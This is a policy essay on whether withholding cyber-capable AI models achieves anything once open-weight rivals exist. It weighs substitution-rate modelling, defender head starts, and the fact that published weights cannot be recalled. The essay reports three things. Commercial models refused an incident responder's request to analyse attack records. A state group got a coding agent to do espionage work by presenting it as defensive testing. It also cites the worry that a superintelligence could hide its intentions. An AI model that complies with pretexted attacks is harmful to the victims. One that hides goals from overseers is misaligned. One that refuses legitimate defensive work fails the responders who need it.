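1. A developer withholds a model to keep a dangerous ability from people who would misuse it.
2. Another developer publishes the weights of a model with the same ability.
3. Anyone the first developer turned away can download the second model, and nobody can monitor them or take it back.
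4. The refusal therefore denies them nothing. It only sends them to the publisher.

An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, makes a similar argument. It reports that Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured hacking tasks with American models released one to two months earlier, but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. It adds that researchers are getting better at finding bugs with open-weight models. Another Lawfare article questions whether limiting Mythos and GPT-5.5 to a government-approved group for 90 days would achieve much.

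Step 2 is the easiest to dispute, because the published model usually arrives months later and is weaker on the hardest tasks. Whether it has "the same ability" as the withheld model depends on the target. In tests, K3 could sometimes break into a small, undefended company network, so withholding Mythos does little to protect such a company. Withholding it still deprives attackers of a lot of capability if they want to break into a hardened network or find an unknown flaw in a browser.

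Delaying a model's release can be useful even if a substitute is certain to arrive. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, supported the restriction because it gave trusted teams extra time. Restricting a model may also delay the substitute, since rivals cannot easily distil a model that only vetted partners can use. If distillation closes as much of the gap as the Institute for Progress estimates, this delay could be one of the larger benefits of restraint.

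Restraint also affects some attackers much more than others. State hackers will look for a way around a refusal. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that tricked Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 by presenting the work as defensive testing. The agent then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The group got this help from a hosted American model with safeguards, but Anthropic detected the campaign, which it could not have done if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines.

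An attacker with little skill or patience may give up after a refusal or an account ban. Open-weight models make giving up less likely, because cloud companies rent them out cheaply to people who own no chips. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers were concerned GLM-5.2 was making advanced hacking much cheaper and more accessible.

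People who use this argument to support publication also weaken the claim that publishing improves security. If an equal model is already available, a second developer that publishes its own gives nobody anything new, including defenders. Security would then hardly matter to the decision, and the developer might as well decide on commercial grounds.

### Who has to wait

Commey models whom a restriction delays. It can delay only people who lack another route to a similar ability, such as stealing the weights, distilling a hosted model, buying access through an intermediary or downloading a rival's model. Each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, at an average rate of λ per year:

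expected wait in years = 1 ÷ λ

chance of having a substitute after t years = 1 − e^(−λt)

Commey's main example sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and at 0.70 for defenders, meaning the many organisations and volunteers who protect software. The expected waits are 1.05 years and 1.43 years. After one year:

adversaries: 1 − e^(−0.95) ≈ 61% would already have a substitute

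defenders: 1 − e^(−0.70) ≈ 50% would already have one

If the developer had published its model at the start, everyone would have it. Publication therefore adds 39% of the model's usefulness for adversaries and 50% for defenders. Casual attackers have no other way to get the model, so they gain nearly all of its usefulness.

On these numbers, a restriction meant to slow down attackers slows defenders more. Publication may still be the wrong choice. Suppose the model does as much harm in an attacker's hands as it prevents in a defender's, and all three groups count equally. Publication then adds 0.50 of protection and 0.39 + 1.00 = 1.39 of harm. If casual attackers do only a tenth as much damage with the model as skilled ones, the harm falls to 0.39 + 0.10 = 0.49, about equal to the protection. The result therefore depends heavily on how much harm unskilled people can do with a strong model,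 which Commey lists among the things researchers have yet to measure.

The rates are also assumptions. Commey chose them for illustration and says the available evidence does not settle them. If λ were 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, publication would add 82% for adversaries and 22% for defenders.

In this model, a rival's published weights are one more route to a substitute, and the rates of separate routes add up. If open-weight models give every group a route with an average wait of six months, about how far they trailed closed models in 2026, each group's rate rises by 2 per year, to 2.95 for adversaries, 2.70 for defenders and 2 for casual attackers. The table shows how much of the restricted model's usefulness the restriction still denies to each group, which is also what publishing that model would add.

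| Group | After 1 year, no open rival | After 3 months, open rivals | After 1 year, open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 39% | 48% | 5% |
| Defenders | 50% | 51% | 7% |
| Casual attackers | 100% | 61% | 14% |

After a year, a developer's restraint denies very little to anyone, as people who call it futile would predict. After three months, it still denies skilled attackers about half of the model's usefulness, and casual attackers more. This calculation assumes that a published model is an adequate substitute for every purpose, which isn't true for the hardest attacks.

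Commey compares four release policies: keeping the model under controlled access, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with hardly any. Publishing with hardly any safeguards is best when casual misuse is very low, because safeguards would then mostly hinder legitimate users. As misuse rises, publishing with safeguards becomes best, followed by giving defenders a head start. Controlled access is best when misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find a substitute.

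Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them and controlled access in 18.3%. When Commey widened the range of each input, the shares became 33.4% and 32.3%. The shares depend so much on the chosen ranges that they are weak evidence of which policy is likely to be right.

### A head start for defenders

Project Glasswing resembles Commey's second policy, the defender-first window, although Anthropic never promised to publish Mythos's weights. Such a window helps only if defenders put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders deploy at an average rate of μ per year, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ and the window lasts τ years, the chance that a typical defender finishes in time is:

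μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's example sets μ at 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average. With λ at 0.95, their chance of a head start is 42% for a 90-day window and 70% for a one-year window. It would reach only 72% if the window never closed, because some adversaries would still find a substitute first. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries fast (λ = 4), even a one-year window gives only an 11% chance.

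The developer also doesn't fully control when the window closes. Z.ai scheduled the release of GLM-5.3's weights for the end of August, about 140 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If GLM-5.3 was an adequate substitute, Z.ai in effect closed Anthropic's window. Under the formula, a typical defender had about a 54% chance of having finished by then.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's partners used the time to find more flaws. A social media post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a paper that compares 13 large American firms in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. The 13 disclosed about 36 more flaws a month each, on a base of 29, a gain of about 120%. The gain is only about 40% when they are compared with 26 large firms from outside China. Anthropic chose the participants, and firms that were already good at finding flaws may have been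 more likely to get in.

jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, a personal blog post, argues that the hard part of fixing flaws is deploying the patches, since critical systems often need physical access or a carefully staged rollout. Attackers can also study a published patch to learn about the flaw it fixes. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview built eight complete attacks on Windows from 21 patches without seeing the source code. A head start that produces many patches therefore protects organisations that install them quickly, but may leave slower ones worse off until they update.

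### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer can publish a withheld model later but can never take back a published one. Commey represents this as a one-time loss at publication. Closed models can cause lasting losses too, for example if thieves break into the provider, a government takes political control of it, or a failure hits all of its customers at once. In Commey's runs, controlled access was best 25.8% of the time when the risk of such losses was low and 12.7% when it was high. The June order on Anthropic's models was a mild, temporary example of such a loss.

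Once one company publishes a model with a dangerous ability, other companies with similar models lose revenue by holding theirs back and do little for safety. If five companies have such models and each independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The least cautious company can therefore make the ability public even if the other four hold back.

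Z.ai's precautions with GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's with K3.1 Pro did not keep either model's weights from the public for long. Commey notes that American chip controls may slow the training of future substitutes but cannot stop a Chinese lab from publishing a model it has already trained.

### Whether to limit open releases

People who want to limit open releases worry most about models that can carry out cyberattacks themselves. Attackers have exploited only 5% to 6% of discovered flaws, according to Just Security, a website on national security law. Building a working attack takes experts a lot of time, but Mythos can do it alone, perhaps within minutes or hours of a flaw's discovery. Just Security warns that this could make high-end hacking possible for many more governments and criminal groups. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in April that it would be "an actual disaster"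 if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos, according to Lambert.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the current restrictions excessive and probably counterproductive for security in the long run. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) points out that a US ban on Chinese models would have kept Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to respond to July's break-in. According to Commey, Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which refused to analyse its records of the attack because the records contained real attack code. It then used GLM-5.2 to work through more than 17,000 recorded events.

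The incident is weak evidence for publishing the most dangerous models, because defenders could get emergency help in other ways. Commey suggests that critical organisations could keep a vetted model on their own machines without its developer having to publish it, or that providers could offer an emergency mode to identified responders.

Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has defended open weights since the Mythos announcement. In the autumn he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had leaked in April. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month when he wrote this, and he saw little evidence of new harm. A wave of disclosures of serious flaws followed, which some people called "Black October", along with more reports of hacks. At the end of October Lambert said he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it and no longer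 sure "fine" was the right word. He now expects an expensive change in how companies maintain software. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, the Firefox exploit Epoch built with GLM-5.3 works only if the victim visits a website the attacker has prepared.

It is hard to tell from October's events who is right. Disclosures would rise whether attackers were using AI to find flaws or defenders were finding them first. Attackers and defenders also had both closed and open-weight models.

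Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that the risk of an AI takeover justifies restrictions before any harm has appeared, because a hostile superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was ready to strike. It argues that criminal hacking does not, because people would see the damage, perhaps billions of dollars' worth, while there was still time to respond. The weakness in this argument is that a government could then restrict new open releases but could not recall the model that had done the damage. Restricting new releases would still help if software companies fixed the flaws the old model could find, and if new attacks needed a newer model.
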